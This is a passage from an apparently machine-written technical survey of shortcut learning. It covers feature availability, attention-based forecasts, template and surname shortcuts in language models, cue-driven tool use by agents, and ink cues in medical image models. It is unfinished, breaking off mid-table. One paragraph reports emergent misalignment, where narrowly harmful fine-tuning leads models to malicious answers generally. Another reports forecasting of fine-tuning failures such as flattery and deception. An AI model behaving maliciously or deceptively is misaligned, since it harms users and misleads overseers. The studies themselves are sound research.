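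The ratio depends on the network and the data as well as the features. On the task of matching first and last numbers, Lovering and colleagues got a ratio of 0.001 with a recurrent network and 50,000 possible numbers, while Cruz and colleagues got 0.29 with a transformer and ten digits. A ratio measured on one model may therefore not hold for another. In both studies of language, the researchers needed labelled examples with only the spurious feature to measure the target's description length. Someone who has such examples already knows which shortcut to worry about, and could add them to the training data.

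### Predictivity and availability

The target feature in these experiments always indicates the correct label, but a real core feature often does not. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in training, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the experiments above, the target has predictivity 1 and the spurious feature has predictivity 1 − p.

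They generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c, each of which tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The network sees 100 input values, computed as

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions. The predictivity of each feature is the probability that its sign gives the right label. The ratio α_s / α_c sets the relative availability. (Hermann and colleagues also made features less available by passing them through layers of a random network.)

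Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class, as in one of the experiments. Fisher's linear discriminant, introduced with the pixel averages, then gives the best possible score, up to a constant factor:

score = 0.27 z_s + 0.66 z_c

The best classifier puts about two and a half times as much weight on the core feature as on the shortcut. Multiplying α_s by 64 makes the shortcut take up far more of the input, but the shortcut carries no more information about the label. The best classifier's weight on that direction is then 64 times smaller, and its predictions are the same as before.

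Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. With enough amplification, they relied more on the 85% feature than on the 90% one. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce the bias, while networks with linear units stayed close to the best classifier on the same data.

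Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling each feature. For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. For a ReLU network, the more sensitive feature is the one with the larger value of

availability × μ

where μ is the distance of the class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. In the example, μ is 1.036 for the shortcut and 1.282 for the core feature, so an availability ratio above 1.282 / 1.036 = 1.24 is enough to tip the balance. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. The two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ only from the ninth, and the proof replaces the ReLU network's exact formula with an approximation.

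In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. A ResNet-18 trained to classify pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background must be more available than the bird, but they infer this from the network's behaviour, so it cannot be used to forecast that behaviour. Their follow-up is closer to a forecast. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, and each change improved accuracy on birds with a misleading background.

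### Attention patterns as forecasts

Description length and availability apply to a whole set of training runs. Two networks with the same design and data can still learn different rules because they start from different random weights, and telling them apart requires a measurement on the trained networks themselves. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made such measurements on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings:

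| String | Equal numbers of "(" and ")" | Properly nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)) | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Test only |

A string is properly nested if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. In the last string, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third bracket, which Li and colleagues call a violation.

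All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the test strings, 24% of them followed the counting rule perfectly, and about 10% rejected at least nine strings in ten, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between. Another 18 networks, all with a single layer, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. A forecast that considered only the two rules that fit the training data would have missed this third rule. It gets half the negative training examples wrong, so the networks could not have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on.

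When a transformer processes a position, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions. These weights add up to 1 and form an attention pattern, which shows which tokens the head reads. Li and colleagues measured attention at the last position, where the network gives its answer, and searched for heads that separated violations from all other brackets. A head qualified if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, it gave every violation more weight than every other bracket, or gave every violation less.

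Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule more often than not. About a third of the networks that followed the rule lacked the head, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence. Li and colleagues tested the forecast on unseen networks using the AUROC, the probability that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

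| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings here are the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If someone has already trained similar networks with the same settings, those settings give the best forecast, and there is no need to examine the network's internals. The attention patterns are useful when the settings are new, though they too become less reliable.

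Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. In the training data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gives the right question. The two rules disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 79 networks, 59 had a head that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention, and 76% of those 59 followed the main-clause rule. The published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 networks (67%) followed that rule, so finding such a head raises the probability by only nine percentage points. Not finding one is more informative, because only about 8 of the other 20 networks followed the rule.

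### Whether a forecast needs a cause

A natural explanation for the bracket results is that the heads find violations and the networks use them to reject the string. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, this change should have made the networks follow it less often.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation. Other heads attended to violations only if the string ended with too many closing brackets. All the test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so on "())(" such a head attends to the first, second and fourth brackets but not to the third, which is the violation. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more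 often after the ablation, so the heads had been reducing the use of the rule that their presence predicted. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, with smaller effects.

Li and colleagues made the forecasts from the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, but the reversal appeared when they classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings, where a quarter of the heads of the second type switched to favouring violations. When they classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a real forecast would have to, ablation tended to reduce use of the nesting rule for both types. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence that the patterns used in the forecast oppose the rule. It still shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and oppose it, since the heads classified on the test strings were also much more common in networks that followed the rule. In the question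 networks there was no reversal, and ablating the heads changed use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the bracket result as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

Li and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be useful for prediction without being causal. Genetics researchers, for example, can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without knowing how the two are related. A head could likewise be a by-product of learning the nesting rule. This seems right for forecasts, but forecasting without a known cause requires a collection of comparable networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. Li and colleagues had hundreds of these networks. Someone with a single large model has no such collection, and has less reason to trust that a pattern means the same thing in that model. Repairing a model also still requires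 causal knowledge. For example, amplifying the second type of head to strengthen the nesting rule would have weakened the rule instead.

Causal tests on familiar data have a similar weakness, however. In the bracket networks, the ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings had a correlation of 0.24. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal findings often fail to hold when the data change, and that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and changing the neuron would have the same effect in either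 case. The explanation then has the same problem as the network, because two rules fit everything seen so far. An ablation on sentences about female doctors would help to distinguish the two rules, but anyone who has those sentences could instead run the model on them and read the translations.

### Tests on larger models

The bracket networks had at most 153,000 parameters and the question networks about 19 million. Lovering and colleagues used T5-base, which has about 220 million. Cruz and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-large, with 774 million, but their hardware could not handle the description-length measurements for it, so they used the values from the smaller GPT-2. None of these three studies includes a model close to the size of current ones. Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less and be harder to interpret in larger models.

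In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tested a later forecast on somewhat larger models. They studied how language models continue sentences such as "Sue cried because". A model that matches the pronoun to the name will write "she", while one that uses the more common pronoun in the training text as a whole will write "he". For "Tom cried because", both rules give "he". In a model with 11.5 million parameters trained on web text, accuracy on names like Sue reached 94% early in training and later fell to almost zero, while the model continued to get names like Tom right. On TinyStories, where "she" often follows a female name, models kept matching the pronoun to the name in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar recorded their predictions before seeing the results. Forecasts based on description length or attention patterns have not been tested this way.

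To vary the evidence within one corpus, they edited TinyStories so that "an" became "a" before some words beginning with a vowel. Accuracy on the "a"/"an" rule fell steadily from 96% to zero as the share of edited cases rose. In the reverse experiment, they added examples of "she" after female names to the web text, at up to three times their frequency in TinyStories. This did not clearly restore the pronoun rule in any run, so a forecast based on frequency alone would have been wrong.

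Li and Sreedhar found that the same rule appeared early in the training of every public model they examined, including Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The rule later collapsed in the smallest Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that smaller models would lose more of the rule, though some of their more exact predictions failed. All the Pythia models learned from the same collection of text, so the frequency of the evidence can't explain why they differed. A forecast based on a small model may therefore be wrong about which rule a large one will follow.

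The clearest case of two competing rules in large language models is emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice on a single subject, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. The data fit both a rule of behaving badly on that subject and a rule of behaving badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that experts surveyed in advance did not predict this result. The researchers found that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Efficiency plays a role here like that of extractability, but Soligo and colleagues measured it to explain an effect that was already known.

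Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to forecast such effects before training. Their questions ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A method that combined four measurements reached 0.80 on five models that were stronger than any used to develop it, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and on datasets it had not met before. The measurements were:

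- how consistently the dataset pushes towards the failure, as judged by a language model that inspects it
- how strongly it pushes towards any failure at all
- how often that failure has appeared after fine-tuning other models
- how often the target model already shows it

The first two resemble evidence, and the third partly resembles extractability because it reflects how readily models pick up the behaviour. The forecast relied mostly on the dataset, and the target model's earlier behaviour added little. Chen and colleagues did not design the datasets so that two specified rules fit them equally well, and they measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. They showed that training data can be used to forecast broad changes in large models, but they did not test whether extractability determines which of two rules a model follows.

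For images, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared 48 networks, the largest of them standard ResNet50 and vision transformer models. For each class, they identified the connections that a network uses to recognise it, known as a circuit, and compared these circuits across photographs, sketches and other styles of picture:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

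The ranking of networks by this score correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard activation-based measures. The score forecasts how well a network will do but not which rule it will follow, so two networks with the same score could fail on different pictures.

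## Sentence templates, stray cues and medical images in large models

In most of the shortcut experiments described so far, researchers planted the correlation themselves and trained a fairly small network on it. Nobody has checked a large language model's training text for every such correlation, and developers often keep the text private. To show that a released model relies on a shortcut, researchers have to guess the cue, change it and see whether the output changes. Even then, they may not know whether the training data contained the correlation. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted a shortcut in a language model and then looked for similar behaviour in released models.

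### Sentence structure and subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models connect the grammatical structure of a question with its subject area. The paper represents this structure as a template, a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most training questions with this template are about geography, a model could treat the template as a sign that the answer is a place. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but has almost the same structure, and a trained model still answered "France".

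That answer could also come from remembering that Paris goes with France. To separate the two explanations, Shaib and colleagues took pairs of related names from a Wikipedia-based collection, sorted them by type of relation (country, occupation, genre and so on), and wrote sentences for each type using its own template. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these sentences. A model that had only memorised the pairs would complete them correctly in any template. The table shows the share of correct completions for the largest model, with the template it had learned for that relation and with another relation's template.

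| Version of the sentence | Example for the country relation | Own template | Other template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 0.93 | 0.56 |
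| Random words, same parts of speech | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different structure | A fundamental association exists between Paris and … | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the two smaller models, accuracy on the first three versions fell by 0.41 to 0.51, so a larger model did not solve the problem. The template clearly affects the answer, but it is less clear that every changed answer is a mistake. Shaib and colleagues worded all the sentences neutrally, saying only that two things were related, so the template was the main clue to which relation they wanted. One model completed the country sentence for the United Kingdom with "England", which counted as wrong because the stored answer was "London". The antonym example is also a doubtful test, because lacking a detachment amounts to being attached. The low scores for random words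 show that the template alone was not enough to produce the answer.

To test models as released, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a fine-tuning collection that inserts examples from many datasets into fixed templates. They did not know which templates each model had learned to connect with a task, so they sorted the templates by the model's answers. If a model answered an example correctly with a template's exact wording, they called that template in-domain for the example. Otherwise, they called it cross-domain. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested again. The tasks included labeling the sentiment of tweets and judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

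| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | Sentence pairs, in-domain | Sentence pairs, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Sorting templates by the model's results builds part of this gap into the test. If a model misreads an awkward template for a reason unrelated to subject areas, the template is classified as cross-domain, and the model will probably misread the synonym version too. The gap would then look like a learned link between structure and subject even if no such link existed. Counting how often each template accompanies each task in the training data would avoid the problem, but OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets. Shaib and colleagues call their results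 for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models. The planted experiment is good evidence that language models can learn to rely on templates, but the evidence that released models do so is much weaker.

### Confident wrong answers

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false or invented statement. Many detectors rely on the model being less confident when it hallucinates, but a spurious correlation can make it confident in a wrong answer.

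Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes, such as birth city and employer. A number ρ between 0 and 1 set the strength of the correlation. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the attribute was a random choice from all K possible values. The share of people whose attribute matches their surname is therefore

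ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

With 100 possible cities, this is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9. Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on text about 10,000 of the people. They then asked the models where 2,000 of these people were born, and where people invented by changing the middle names were born. Any answer about the invented people is a hallucination, because the training data contain nothing about them.

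One of the detectors was perplexity, which for a single-token answer is 1 divided by the token's probability. If the model gives a known person's city a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01. When ρ is 0, an unfamiliar name gives no information about the city, so each of the 100 cities gets a probability of about 0.01. The perplexity is then 100, which is easy to distinguish from 1.01. When ρ is 0.9, the surname alone justifies a probability of about 0.9, and the perplexity is 1.11, nearly the same as for a known person.

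The other detectors used the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a score computed from the attention heads, and a linear probe trained to recognise hallucinations from the activations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most methods no longer had reasonable precision. The probe also failed, even though Wang and colleagues had picked the layer where it did best in training. They found the same pattern after further training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Linking the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about also weakened most detectors. Perplexity, which had been almost perfect without the link, declined the most.

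Training models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Most of the drop in correct answers came from models wrongly refusing to answer.

The models' confidence was reasonable, because if the unfamiliar people had been real and had received their attributes in the same way, a guess from the surname would have been right nine times in ten. The detectors failed because a high probability does not show whether the model learned a fact about a person or guessed from people with the same surname. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks. If 99% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.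 With enough data, the prediction approaches 0.98 even for examples the method has never seen, so these guesses pass any confidence threshold below that. A method that only memorised its training data would be easy to check, but it would not generalise.

To look for the effect in released models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without a known ρ, they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

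overlap = articles that mention both names / articles that mention at least one

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

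GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently when question and answer overlapped more. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, whose internals are available, all the detectors got worse as overlap rose. On the fifth of questions with the most overlap, most detectors were "barely above random". These results fit the planted experiment but do not establish the cause, since nobody changed the associations in these models' training data. The averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also seem to include correct answers, which could account for some of the extra confidence.

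Probes do work in some cases. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations and found that supervised probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one benchmark, while methods trained without labels stayed near chance. On some other benchmarks, a classifier that saw only the text could do well because the wording of the prompts revealed which answers were hallucinations. A detector can therefore rely on a shortcut too, and its average score does not show how it performs on strongly associated wrong answers.

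### Tools chosen from a stray cue

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a shortcut for choosing its actions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually benefit from Python. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions, so the agent could learn to search whenever it saw the cue.

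Their counterfactual test gave the agent the same mathematics question with and without the cue:

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

Only the cue in the question changes, so a difference in search rate shows that the agent uses the cue. The table gives search rates for new questions from DeepMath, which supplied the training problems, and for questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

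| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without cue | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer inside tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest effect is 39.2 percentage points (40.1 − 0.9). In agents trained without a cue, adding one to the question raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The problem was sometimes hard to detect from final answers. Accuracy on DeepMath was 53.4% with the web-index label and 54.0% without it, because an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Even worst-group accuracy might miss a shortcut like this, because it also counts only final answers.

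The reverse experiment did not produce a clear shortcut. Yang and colleagues added code-related cues to the mathematics questions, but these hardly increased unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The researchers suggest that an agent forms a shortcut only to a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

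The code cues might instead have been too weakly connected to Python, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the two kinds of question. Search-related cues on mathematics questions again had little effect. Code-related cues on factual questions, where the agent had learned to use search, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. For a cue to have much effect, therefore, the agent had to be competent with the tool and the cue had to suggest it, perhaps because such a link is easier to learn, much as a more extractable feature is.

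Counterexamples weakened the shortcut. The effect of the answer-tag instruction on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual to 11.7 points when 80% were, and to zero when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but Yang and colleagues trained only one agent per setting, so its exact position is uncertain.

They removed the shortcut by using another model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward if it was not. The cue then changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics held up. But the published comparison covers only mathematics, and an agent that had stopped searching would get the same low search rates. The results therefore do not show whether this agent still searched when a factual question required it.

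Released models also respond to small details when choosing tools. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice between tools that did the same job. One comparison used two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the first tool used "to" and the second used "recipient_id", the models chose the second 1–10% of the time. When the second used "receiver" instead, they chose it 35–51% of the time. Models also often picked the first tool listed when only the tools' names differed. *BiasBusters* (2025) had already rotated the order of interchangeable tools to control for this preference in older models.

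These preferences are not necessarily shortcuts, because every tool could do the job. "Recipient_id" suggests an account number, so it is sensible to avoid it when the user has given an email address. When a request included a second recipient to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Li and colleagues show that released models use these details, but not that the details lead them to choose a tool that fails.

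### Finding visual shortcuts in medical models

All these experiments began with a cue that the researchers already suspected. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, instead searched through thousands of possible cues. Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and the main task was to judge whether a skin lesion was benign or malignant. The method has four steps:

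1. A separate model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each of up to 20,000 words or medical terms matches each photograph.
2. For each concept, a regression finds the direction v in the tested model's activations that best predicts these scores.
3. The gradient g gives the change in the log-probability of "malignant" for a small change in each activation. The concept's sensitivity is the average of g·v over all the photographs.
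4. The analysis is repeated on resampled sets of photographs to find concepts whose sensitivity reliably differs from zero.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with gradient g = (0.3, −0.1) and concept direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity would be 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so a step of 0.1 along v would raise the log-probability of "malignant" by about 0.018. The regression shows only that a concept is decodable, while the gradient tests whether the output depends on that concept's direction, at least for small changes. Testing 20,000 concepts at the usual 5% threshold would produce many false alarms, so the method divides the threshold by the number of concepts, giving 0.0000025.

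Janizek and colleagues tested the method on shortcuts they had planted. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on pictures of simple shapes in which one feature always indicated the label. A second feature appeared in 10% of the positive pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so the model could learn to treat it as a sign of "negative". For the analysis, they used pictures with this correlation reversed, where the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive pictures and 20% of the negative ones. The model could still get the right label from the first feature, so the second feature tended to appear alongside the answer "positive", whether or not it contributed to that answer.

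Visual concept ranking gave the second feature the expected negative direction in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concepts with outputs. The simpler method did slightly better when the training and analysis pictures had similar correlations, so the gradients used by visual concept ranking help when those correlations differ. Visual concept ranking failed for features defined by position, such as left and right.

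Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to OpenFlamingo models as released. In OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small spots of bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The photographs that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy, so ink indicates that a doctor was already suspicious. The analysis suggested that ink would affect the model's answers for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for lighter skin only when the prompt had no examples. They tested this by drawing purple dots on generated pictures of healthy skin, and the results matched.

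In OpenFlamingo-4B, concepts such as "neck" and "hair" corresponded to photographs of faces and scalps. Placing skin patches on a face or scalp background lowered the predicted probability of malignancy, as the ranking had suggested. In chest X-rays, the concept "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker leads and other devices, which again indicate that doctors already considered the patient ill. The researchers did not edit the X-rays to test the concept's effect.

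The edits are the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a released model uses a medically irrelevant cue. They do not show how often ink would change a real diagnosis, because the generated pictures contained no lesions. They also do not show where the models learned the association. Concept names can mislead, as "tattoo" did, so a person has to look at the photographs before deciding what to edit.

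Visual concept ranking needs a model's gradients, which companies do not provide for their commercial models. A simpler test is to remove the image. According to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.9% on a set of medical image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.6% on the same questions without the images. Some of the correct answers given without the images may be legitimate, since a written description of symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis. *MedQA-MM* (2026) therefore also tests models on the answer options alone. A score above chance on that test must come from something other than information about the patient, such as one option being unusually specific.

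## Tracing a regularity to the training data

Pictures of skin with purple dots on them showed that a multimodal model responds to ink, but not which training photographs caused this. Data attribution tries to identify the training data responsible for a behaviour by estimating how a model would behave if that data changed. It describes a regularity as a dependence on the data, such as "without the photographs of camels on sand, the network would label this cow correctly". Researchers have written these dependences as weighted sums over training examples, as the estimated effect of a single example, and as the response of part of a network to a change in the whole training distribution.

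### Weighted sums over training examples

Choose a test photograph x, train a network on some subset S of the training set, and record f(x, S), the margin by which the network favours the correct label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a simple sum can often approximate the result. They call the sum a datamodel, and Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, use it in this form:

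average of f(x, S) ≈ θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d

Here d is the number of training examples, sᵢ is 1 if S includes example i and 0 otherwise, and θᵢ is the weight of example i for this test photograph. Suppose the test photograph shows a cow on sand and the training set has only three photographs. Their (invented) weights are 0.5 for a cow on grass, 1.5 for a cow on sand and −1.2 for a camel on sand.

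| Photographs included | Predicted margin for "cow" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.8 | Cow |
| All but the cow on sand | 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 | Camel |
| All but the camel | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | Cow |

Any camel photograph might count somewhat against the answer "cow". But if the network ignored backgrounds, this one would count no more against a cow on sand than against a cow on grass. Comparing the camel photograph's weights for the two test photographs would therefore show how much the sand matters.

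Thousands of training examples have too many subsets to train a network on each one, so researchers train networks on many random subsets and fit the weights by linear regression, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. The weights describe the training procedure rather than any single network, because they average over the randomness of individual runs.

### Subtracting what two training methods share

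Shah and colleagues used datamodels to find features that one way of training relies on and another does not. Weight i refers to the same training example in both datamodels, so they can compare the two directly, even for networks with different architectures. For each test example, they scale both lists of weights to length 1 and remove from the first everything that points in the direction of the second:

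residual = θ⁽¹⁾ − (θ⁽¹⁾·θ⁽²⁾) θ⁽²⁾

Suppose a test photograph shows a yellow landbird, and three training photographs show a bird of the same species, a yellow bird of another species and a brown bird, in that order. If the first method's weights are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the second's are (1, 0, 0), their dot product is 0.8 and the residual is (0, 0.6, 0). The residual removes the bird of the same species, which both methods rely on, and keeps the other yellow bird, which suggests that only the first method uses colour.

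Real residuals have thousands of entries, so Shah and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the residuals vary most across the test set. They look at the test photographs whose residuals lie furthest along each direction, guess what those photographs have in common, and check the guess by adding that feature to other photographs.

In one comparison, Shah and colleagues used Waterbirds, the dataset in which most birds appear on a matching background. ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet averaged 89.1% accuracy, and networks trained from random weights averaged 63.9%. The method picked out a group of yellow landbirds for the networks without pretraining and a group of landbirds with human faces in the background for the pretrained networks. The researchers then pasted yellow squares or faces into test photographs and measured how much the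 networks' average confidence in "landbird" changed. The table gives the figures from the paper's introduction.

| Edit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12% | −4% |
| Human face in the background | −1% | +4% |

A chart caption in the same paper gives smaller effects in the same direction, +9% and −2% for the square and 0% and +3% for the face, presumably for patches of a different size. Pretraining removed one spurious cue and introduced a weaker one. This matters because most of the Waterbirds repairs described earlier start from pretrained networks.

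The edits show that the networks use these features, but only retraining without the training photographs that have large weights would show whether those photographs are responsible. The subtraction also hides anything that both methods rely on in the same way, which may be why the planted match between bird and background is not one of the two features that Shah and colleagues report.

The method finds differences that an accuracy comparison could have missed. Shah and colleagues obtained similar directions when they used only test examples on which the two kinds of network gave the same answer. The main drawback is the computation needed to train so many networks, although a tenth as many gave similar datamodels.

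### The effect of one example without retraining

For a large language model, even a tenth as many training runs is far too many. An influence function instead estimates, from a single trained model, what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more. The extra weight pulls the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on z. The other examples resist, and they resist most in directions where the total loss curves steeply upwards. If ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian, the table of these curvatures, the parameters move in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(z). The effect on a query q, such as a sentence whose probability the researcher wants to explain, follows from the gradient of the loss on q:

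influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence is large when the same parameter change would reduce the loss on both the training example z and the query q without raising the loss much on the rest of the data. With this choice of sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight should reduce the loss on q.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇L(q) = (2, 1), ∇L(z) = (1, 3) and curvatures of 4 and 1. The influence is 2 × 1 / 4 + 1 × 3 / 1 = 3.5. Without the correction for curvature it would be 5, and the first parameter would account for 40% of the total instead of 14%.

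The formula estimates the effect of retraining only if the loss curves upwards in every direction and training has reached the minimum of the loss. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. The Hessian of a language model is also far too large to compute and invert, so researchers use approximations. They therefore need experiments to test whether the scores predict the effect of retraining in practice.

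### Whether influential examples have the right property

A training sentence can score highly for a query about reflexive pronouns because it contains a reflexive pronoun, or because it contains some other word that often appears near one. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test to separate these cases:

1. Choose a property, such as reflexive pronouns or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and remove the training sentences that carry it.
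2. Train one model on the full text and another on what is left.
3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check how many of the most influential sentences for those queries come from the removed set.

They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar queries were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and they ranked training sentences by

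influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect one

The table gives the best result among three ways of approximating the Hessian, for the largest models.

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that carry it |
|---|---|
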